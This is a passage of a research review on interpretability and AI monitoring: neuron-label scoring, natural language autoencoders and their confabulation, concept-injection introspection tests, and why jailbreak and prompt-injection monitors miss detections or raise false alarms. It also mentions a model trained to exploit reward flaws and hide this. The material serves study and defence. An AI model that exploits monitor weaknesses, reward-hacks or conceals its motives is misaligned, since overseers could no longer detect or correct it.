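*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) added a significance test to neuron labelling. The method, INVERT, scores a label by its AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how well the neuron's activation ranks images with the concept above images without it. INVERT searches both single concepts and combinations, such as "trailer truck or garbage truck", for the label with the highest AUC.

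The AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether two groups of numbers come from the same distribution. INVERT can therefore report a p-value for each label. In one example, a poor label for a neuron had a p-value of 0.35, so there was no good evidence that the neuron responded to the concept.

But the test assumes that someone chose the label in advance, and INVERT chooses the best of many. The image collection that Bykov and colleagues used has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. If a neuron responded at random, its AUC for any one class would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.041. About half of all random neurons would reach an AUC of 0.63, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, on at least one class. INVERT also tries 473 broader categories, as well as combinations of labels, so a score that high is even more likely to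 occur by chance.

This is not a serious problem for its best labels. One neuron's label, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", had an AUC of 0.96, far higher than chance could produce. The greater risk is that a statistically significant label may still describe the neuron poorly. For a category that covers a tenth of the images, an AUC of 0.52 would be more than four standard deviations above 0.5, even though the neuron would hardly distinguish those images from the rest.

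Bykov and colleagues also applied INVERT to the output neurons of three image classifiers, whose correct labels are known. INVERT found the correct label for 73% to 87% of these neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for *Network Dissection*. But every output neuron has a correct label on the list, so this experiment couldn't test whether INVERT can report that no label on the list is correct.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

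Suppose a neuron fires on images of pets and nothing else. If a label's score is the share of firing images that show the concept, "animal" scores as well as "pet". If the score is instead the share of the concept's images that make the neuron fire, "dog" scores as well as "pet".

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned these two failures into tests for 18 scoring measures. Both tests start with labels that fit and change them in a way that should lower the score. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad. They counted any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in both tests,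 on real networks and on simulated ideal neurons. The table gives results for some of the measures on real networks.

| Measure | Drops with missing labels | Drops with extra labels | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of firing inputs that show the concept | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Share of the concept's inputs that make the neuron fire | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| INVERT's AUC | 53% | 100% | Fails |
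| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Overlap, as in *Network Dissection* | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |

The other measures that passed were cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to one class of 50 images among 50,000, so that its AUC is 1. If 25 of those images lose their label, the AUC falls only to 0.99975, because the 25 that keep the label tie with them but still outrank the other 49,950 images. The overlap would fall from 1 to 0.5.

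These results cast some doubt on the description scores for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 passages where the latent was active and 50 where it was not. With this even split, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, which dropped for only 54% of neurons in the extra-labels test. Some descriptions may therefore have scored high despite being too broad, for both trained and random dictionaries.

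In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues pooled the scores of all pairs of neurons and labels and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. To do well, a measure must score correct pairs above wrong ones even across different neurons, which comes close to requiring an absolute score. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, while INVERT's AUC reached 0.76. But every neuron again had a correct label among the candidates, so the experiment didn't show where to set a cut-off for neurons without a correct label.

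### A guarantee that needs the right answer on the list

Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, applied it to CLIP on 15 collections of images. The method needs $N$ labelled images for calibration. In its simplest version, it subtracts the softmax probability of each image's correct label from 1, so a high result means a poor fit. For an error rate of $\alpha$, it sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

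$$\lceil (N + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

as its threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new image gets every label whose result is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest result. If that result is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that any order of the 100 images is equally likely. The result for the new image's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains that label at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets tend to be larger.

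The argument depends on the rank of the correct label, so that label must be on the list. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues define the possible labels as the listed classes. With a list of dog, wolf and fox, the example above returns the set {dog} for both the dog and the teapot. If a fifth of all images were out of set, coverage would fall from 90% to about 72%, and the output wouldn't show which sets were affected. The method can't report absence by returning an empty set here, because the largest of three probabilities is always at least a third. With a longer list the set can be empty, but that would only mean that the softmax was nearly flat.

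The same reasoning about ranks can give a guarantee about absence if the calibration cases lack the concept. If $b$ of $B$ such cases score at least as high as the new case, the p-value is $(1 + b)/(B + 1)$, as for the random networks. A tool that reports the concept only when this value is 0.01 or less will wrongly report it in at most 1% of new cases without it, on average, as long as those cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Calibrating on calm conversations would therefore give no guarantee for computer code.

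### Reading presence from the highest token

A language model computes a score for a concept at every token, so a tool that decides whether a whole text contains the concept has to get one result from many scores. Many tools average the scores or use the last one. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that most tokens labelled with a concept score no higher than background tokens. In one collection of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the labelled tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. But a few tokens, which they call SuperActivators, scored far higher, and most images with the concept had at least one. In a photo of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the heat maps for "animal" and "person" both lit up around the reflection, but only "animal" had any SuperActivators.

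Their detector reports a concept if the highest token score passes a threshold, which they set for each concept using samples with and without it. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real cases found and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives results for concept vectors in a version of Llama 3.2 that takes both images and text as input. The alternatives included averaging the tokens and prompting the model directly.

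| Data | Best alternative | Highest token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (photos) | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (photos) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials and surfaces) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The largest gain was 0.14, on COCO. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of the labelled tokens passed the threshold, because a lower threshold let in too much background. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this pattern to attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Some parts of attention both read a concept and write it back, which widens the gaps between scores, fastest among the highest scores. The exact threshold mattered little for sparse autoencoder latents, perhaps because their training already makes them inactive on most tokens.

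Using a text's highest-scoring token also means choosing the best of many. If 2% of background tokens pass a threshold, a text of 100 independent background tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one that does. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold on the highest score in each sample, but a threshold set on short comments would probably cause more false positives in long transcripts.

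The gains are substantial, but an F1 of 0.45 for emotions is still low. If the detector missed emotions as often as it wrongly reported them, more than half of its reports would be wrong. F1 also doesn't count the samples where the detector correctly reports nothing, so it doesn't show how often the detector reports joy in texts without any. The samples without joy came from the same collection as those with it, so a threshold that works for them might not work for unrelated text, such as a line of arithmetic.

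## Do written explanations and self-reports avoid the problem?

A tool that describes activations in plain English doesn't need a prewritten list of concepts. For a line of arithmetic, it could write "adding two numbers" instead of having to choose between "joy" and "fear".

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented such a tool, which they built at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\hat{h}(z)$ the rebuilt version, training minimizes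 the average of

$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

over many activations, all rescaled to length one.

This formula doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalized the verbalizer for moving far from that style. They measured quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

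The reconstruction error is absolute in that it doesn't depend on any other explanation. But it measures how well the words recover a vector, and false words might do that too. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, defines an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction".

### Finding the right activation among many

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a very similar method and applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. To check that the descriptions were specific, Chalnev generated one for each activation in a pool of 1,000, turned each description back into a vector, and looked for the closest activation in the pool. The original activation was the closest in 95.7% of cases and among the five closest in 99.1%.

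This test brings back a candidate set, because being the closest of 1,000 activations is a relative result. Chalnev warned that the test mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. In one word problem, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. That description could still find the right activation if no other activation in the pool came from a text about a woman giving away counted objects. The test would be much harder if the pool contained 1,000 versions of the story with different names and objects.

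The descriptions also left out information that the activations contained. Chalnev took activations from the end of expressions such as "4 * 7 =". The descriptions mostly gave numbers like 5, 10 or 12 whatever the answer was, although a linear probe at the same position read the answer's first digit perfectly for problems of medium difficulty. The opposite error is also possible, because a verbalizer that can recover the problem from the activation may solve it itself and report an answer that the activation did not contain.

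### An account with one false claim

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a harder test on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. The reconstructor served as the judge. It turned a written account $c$ back into a vector, and the account's score was the cosine between that vector and the real activation:

$$s(c) = \cos(\hat{h}(c), h)$$

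Denamganaï took one activation from each of 40 conversations between people and a chatbot, and compared the verbalizer's account of it with several kinds of rival. Some rivals were accounts of other conversations. For others, a separate language model changed one claim in the verbalizer's account and kept 96% to 98% of the wording. In the account of a conversation about trademark compliance, for example, it changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". Some edits merely substituted a near-synonym, so Denamganaï used only the 48% of edited accounts whose meaning had changed according to a language-model judge. These came from 35 conversations.

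| Rival account | How often the verbalizer's own account scored higher |
| --- | --- |
| Account of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same account with one false claim | 60.2% |
| Same account with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The score of 60.2% could be due to chance, since guessing would give 50% and the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, with a standard error of 6.7 points. The mechanical swaps, which changed a word without necessarily making a claim false, scored at chance, which suggests that the score is slightly sensitive to truth. Retrieval did not help to spot the false claims, because it matched the altered accounts to the correct activation from among 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

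The geometry explains much of this. The reconstructor's vector typically misses the real activation by 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the vector by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Such a change increases the error by only about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase Denamganaï measured for accounts with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The score therefore penalized a true account in different words about 30 times as much as a false one in nearly the same words.

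Denamganaï attributes the failure to the training objective, which compares each explanation with one activation and never with a competing explanation, so training doesn't reward an explanation for ruling out a false claim. Denamganaï proposes adding closely matched false explanations to the training, which would reintroduce a comparison.

The experiment has a serious weakness, however, because Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's own account was true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked explanations from what appears to be the same autoencoder and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the explanations' claims. If a claim was already false before it was altered, the reconstructor was choosing between two false claims and should score about 50%. If half of the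 altered claims had originally been true, an overall score of 60.2% would mean a score of about 70% on that half.

The study also covers only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, and none about what the model plans or intends. It ranks accounts within each conversation, so it doesn't show whether one threshold would work across conversations. The reconstructor had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare each account with the real activation. Denamganaï therefore treats the reconstructor's performance as an upper bound on what a person could learn from the explanation alone.

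### Picking out a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more general argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine an explanation with two parts. One identifies the state by linking it to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the other describes what the state does by claiming that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second wouldn't lower the score. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation. Šekrst and Geld compare the explanation to a witness's description that lets the police pick a suspect out of a lineup but doesn't establish what the suspect did that night.

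Šekrst and Geld find support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims about the source text from explanations. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld think the second trend suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest. They also point out that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it should have fallen if training penalized them.

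This argument is convincing about the reconstruction score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on that score alone. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The explanation of the model's activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the activation. In about half of the attempts, the model replaced "rabbit" in the rhyme, most often with "mouse" or "house".

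Another test is harder to explain as a push towards particular words. The model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became much more common. A random vector had less effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but object that it could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, because all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

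The explanations have also led to discoveries that researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

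Evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that it is being tested, is harder to check because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. The rate rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked artificial wording or exam-style formatting could have changed in the same way.

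Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the rate as a "relative metric" for comparing conditions. The rule flags a transcript if any of 50 explanations mentions a test, so the rate depends heavily on how many tokens they sample. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using explanations to generate hypotheses and then testing those by other means. Šekrst and Geld think this works best where it is least needed, because a production model offers no independent record of a hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. Automated auditors with an autoencoder could find the motive even without the model's training data. But their answer could be checked because researchers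 had planted the motive, and no such check would be possible with a model like Claude Mythos Preview, on which Anthropic has also used verbalizers.

### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Researchers use "confabulation" to mean a fluent, plausible detail with no basis in the text or the activation. Lek and colleagues examined explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. According to a language-model judge, between 76.3% and 92.6% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. These figures may overstate the problem, because a correct claim about the model's own processing could count as unsupported. But when another model used the same explanations to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options, it was right 96.6% to 99.0% of the time. An explanation that conveys the topic may be enough to pick correctly from ten options,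 even if most of its details are wrong.

Lek and colleagues then retrained autoencoders for three open models. As the reconstructions improved, the explanations became more useful for answering questions but contained more unsupported claims and worse writing. They also identified information that the usual training cannot reward. Suppose that an explanation fits several possible activations, whose average is $\mu$. If the reconstructor must return a single vector of length one, its lowest possible expected error is

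$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

For example, suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero and the error is 2. An explanation that narrows the choice to left or right is informative, but it gets no credit because the average is still zero.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could plausibly have come from an activation pointing right or up, the explanation "left or right" rules out up and earns a reward. Explanations trained this way were about as useful as before and contained fewer unsupported claims.

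| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual training | Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The improvement was substantial, but most claims still lacked support. The new reward measures how well an explanation predicts the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

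Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reward accuracy more directly. Their system tries to recover the original text from an activation. Training rewards it for preserving the text's meaning and details, with an extra penalty for names and numbers that don't match the source. A separate model then answers questions using only the recovered text. The system scored up to 17.1 points higher than the best earlier method on questions about general meaning, and up to 9.3 points higher on questions about details. Users can also read the recovered text, which helps them see where an error arose. But the system doesn't describe what the model was doing with the text it read.

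Activation oracles, which answer a user's questions about an activation, have a similar problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that changes to the training data made these oracles modestly less vague and less likely to make things up. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a test in which the oracle could not identify what confused a model working on a logic puzzle with key information missing. The oracles did show some ability to choose between plausible reasons why a model had backtracked when they were given the options.

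### Asking the model itself

Researchers can also ask a language model about its own state, and check the answer if they created the state themselves. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for concepts such as bread to a model's activations. He had told the model that this might happen, and he asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

Asking a model whether a concept was injected is an absolute question, because "no" is a possible answer and is correct in trials without an injection. Asking it to name the injected concept assumes there is one, like a lineup where the witness can't answer "none of them". Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measure naming separately by starting the model's answer for it with a statement that it has detected a thought. They consider naming less interesting, because adding a "bread"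 vector late in the network makes that word more likely anyway.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) report in *Did I See It or Think It?* that the most capable Claude models noticed and named about 20% of the injected concepts, with almost no false alarms. They repeated the test on six models that also take images. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts and two much larger open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. For those two models, the table shows the highest rate from any layer, which for Qwen3-235B was a different layer in each column.

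| Model | Study | Noticed | Named correctly | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3 of 972 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0 of 151 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The naming figures for the first two models count only answers with the exact word. Gemma reached 34.7% when close matches in meaning also counted.

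Qwen3-VL-8B noticed most of the injections but could rarely name the injected concept. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts, it produced the concept 8.7% of the time. The vector's ordinary effect on its word choice is therefore enough to explain its few correct names. Gemma produced the concept 3.3% of the time in the same control, far below its 31.3% when asked about an injected thought, so asking about a thought made a difference.

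When Qwen3-235B detected an injected concept but named the wrong one, 74.8% of its guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess common, concrete words. Macar and colleagues also found that detecting a concept and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms in different layers.

A "yes" is strong evidence of an injection only if false alarms are rare. Gemma's rates meet that condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 145. A "no" only roughly halves the odds of an injection, because the model misses more than half of them. Macar and colleagues also tested Gemma before it was trained to be an assistant. That version reported a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its "yes" gave no evidence of an injection. The false alarm rates of zero in the table are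 also uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 9% would still have a 6% chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials.

### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They measured how much an injection changed the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". By this measure, the model appeared to detect up to 97.3% of injections.

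They then made the same injections while asking questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strongest setting, the injection raised the difference by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the control questions. Across 40 settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes". The model would usually still have answered "no", since the difference started at −3.96 and a rise of 3.19 leaves it below zero.

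The same model did well when it had to compare. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A shift that affects every answer equally cancels in a comparison, so it can't explain these results. But the prompts stated that one of the sentences contained an injected thought, so the results show that the model could locate an injection it had been told about, not that it could tell whether there was one.

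### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. Hahami and colleagues used a much smaller model than Lederman and Mahowald did, and training matters as well as size. Macar and colleagues found that false alarms disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after ordinary training on example answers. They also removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, because assistants may learn to deny having thoughts. The share of injections Gemma detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The models may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a thought.

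Detection rates also depend on the layer and strength of the injection. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at one layer and 3.6% at another. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues and Macar and colleagues both injected concepts at layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B and found detection rates of 44.7% and 10.8% respectively, but they used different prompts and strength scales.

Small changes to the prompt can have large effects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then removed the injection before asking about it. Adding a document to the prompt on how a model could access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, the probability rose only to 0.8%. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text worked best.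 The same document lowered the accuracy of a larger Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that false alarms varied just as much. Under one rewording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected, and named associations such as "loyalty" for a dog.

The studies also used different controls for a general "yes" bias. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no change in the probability of "yes" on easy factual questions, but when a probability is near zero, even a large shift in its logit barely changes it. Raising the logit by 3 moves a probability from 50% to 95%, but from 0.001% only to 0.02%. When they asked questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points. Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing logits.

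Lederman and Mahowald used controls closer to the real question. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, which suggests a bias specific to this kind of prompt. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so it does seem to detect some injections. But a false alarm rate of zero without an injection doesn't rule out this bias, because the injection itself causes it.

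Macar and colleagues have further evidence that injections don't simply push the model towards "yes". If an injection worked only by moving the activation along a "yes" direction, reversing the vector should push the model towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model usually noticed and injected the difference between the two vectors in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported a thought both times.

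The timing of the injection mostly affects whether the model names the concept correctly. In most of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the injected vector stayed in place while the model wrote its answer, so it could push the right word into the answer directly. When they removed it before the answer, the model named the concept correctly far less often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues always removed the vector before the answer, and under the best prompt their model still identified several concepts from a list of nine, including "programming" in 99.9% of cases. It never identified "cats" or "bread". They masked the "no injection" option in this test, so the result shows which concept left the strongest trace, but not whether the model could tell that a concept had been injected.

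All these experiments test artificial disturbances. A model that reports a foreign vector may be detecting that its state doesn't fit the context, as Macar and colleagues suggest. A deceptive plan that the model formed itself might fit the context, and none of these studies tested whether a model would report one.

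## When does an internal score justify an alarm?

An internal score justifies an alarm if harmless cases reach it rarely enough, given how uncommon the danger is. To establish this, a monitor's developers need harmless examples that resemble the cases it will be used on. They also need a fixed definition of what counts as one case, and the option of giving no verdict when there is too little evidence.

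AUROC measures only how often a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one, so a high AUROC isn't enough to justify an alarm. A monitor in use has no second case to compare with, so it compares each score with a threshold. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every dangerous case and the rest score below every dangerous case. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases lies above all the dangerous ones and detects none of them.

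Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports almost exactly these results for a monitor. An AI agent read tool output containing planted instructions, and the monitor predicted from the agent's activations whether the agent would follow them. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions in at least one of ten attempts.

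This was a secondary monitor, and the test had two fewer positive cases than planned. The AUROC also measured how well the monitor ranked single attempts, while the alarm applied to whole cases. But Gao's main activation monitor, with an AUROC of 0.80, detected only two of the 38 positive cases.

AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test of predicting whether a model will refuse a request, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% threshold made detection worse.

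### When the danger is rare

Suppose that one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor detects 80% of dangerous cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million cases, 100 are dangerous and the monitor detects 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases, so only 80 of its 10,079 alarms, or 0.8%, are true. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of cases that are dangerous, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

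$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)}$$

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

At a 1% false positive rate, detecting every dangerous case would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 1.0%, so the false positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. A null baseline can estimate the false positive rate, but not that share.

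An alarm from this monitor has a likelihood ratio of 80, well above Royall's standard of 32 for strong evidence. But it raises the odds of danger only from 1 in 9,999 to about 1 in 125, so the case is still almost certainly harmless.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Blocking 125 innocent users for each guilty one would be hard to defend, but sending all of them to a quick second check might be fine. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 64 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 39% would be true. But two checks that use the same activations would probably share many of their mistakes.

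### Thresholds set on the wrong text

Developers usually choose a threshold by scoring harmless examples and finding the value that only, say, 5% exceed. The false positive rate then holds for text like those examples. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens on other text, using detectors that read a model's internal state to recognize jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules). They set each threshold for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

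The table shows results for a detector called MTK on four open models. The last two columns use a threshold set on real users' prompts instead, and detection is averaged over twelve families of jailbreak.

| Model | False positives on real users, curated threshold | False positives on real users, real-user threshold | Detection, real-user threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57% |
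| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 61% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55% |

The threshold was too low because the curated prompts used for calibration got lower scores than real users' prompts did. With 200 calibration prompts, bad luck could explain a false positive rate of up to about 9%, but the observed rates were higher. Equally small samples of real users' prompts also gave lower rates, so sample size wasn't the cause. A linear probe had the same problem, with false positive rates of 12% to 20%.

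The low threshold had also made the detector look better than it was. On Llama-2, MTK detected 97% of jailbreaks with the threshold set on curated prompts and 57% with the one set on real users' prompts. For one family of jailbreaks on that model, the AUROC was 0.94, but detection was 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, because almost all of these prompts scored just below the stricter threshold. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, no detector based on internal states averaged more than 42% detection on any of the four models.

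The same thing can happen to a monitor that reads only text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents whose threshold produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. On new kinds of legitimate request, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of the other's. Raising the threshold this far had also cut detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

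Calibrating on real traffic helps. Tehabsim and colleagues used two collections of real users' prompts, and thresholds set on one worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, but not perfectly. Users' habits also change, so developers would need to keep measuring the false positive rate after deployment.

### A score that depends on its reference prompts

MTK's scores also depend on a set of examples, because the method works by ranking. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and reported 95% detection on Llama-2 with 5% false positives on ordinary prompts. MTK keeps a bank of reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer, it ranks the references by how close their activations are to the new prompt's and records the ranks of the $k$ nearest benign ones.

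If $m_j$ malicious references are closer than the $j$-th nearest benign one, that benign reference is in position $j + m_j$. The average of $j$ from 1 to $k$ is $(k+1)/2$, so the average position is

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the nearest references are, in order, benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious, benign. The benign ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, so $r$ is 3.33. If the bank had lacked the last two malicious references, the benign ones would have been in positions 1, 3 and 4, and $r$ would have been 2.67 for the same prompt and activation.

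The ranks also don't measure how far the references are from the prompt. If every reference were twice as far away, $r$ would not change, so a prompt unlike anything in the bank can get the same ranks as a familiar one. MTK passes the ranks from all the layers to an outlier detector, which is trained on benign prompts and flags unusual sequences. On three of the four models, one family of jailbreaks had fewer malicious references nearby than benign prompts did. A high score therefore means only that a prompt's ranks are unusual, and the prompt may not resemble malicious ones.

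Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references, set a new threshold each time, and measured detection rates at the 5% limit. The main test used replacement prompts built like one family of jailbreaks, and the control used ordinary malicious prompts.

| Replacements | Llama-3, that family | Llama-3, other families | Mistral, that family | Mistral, other families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
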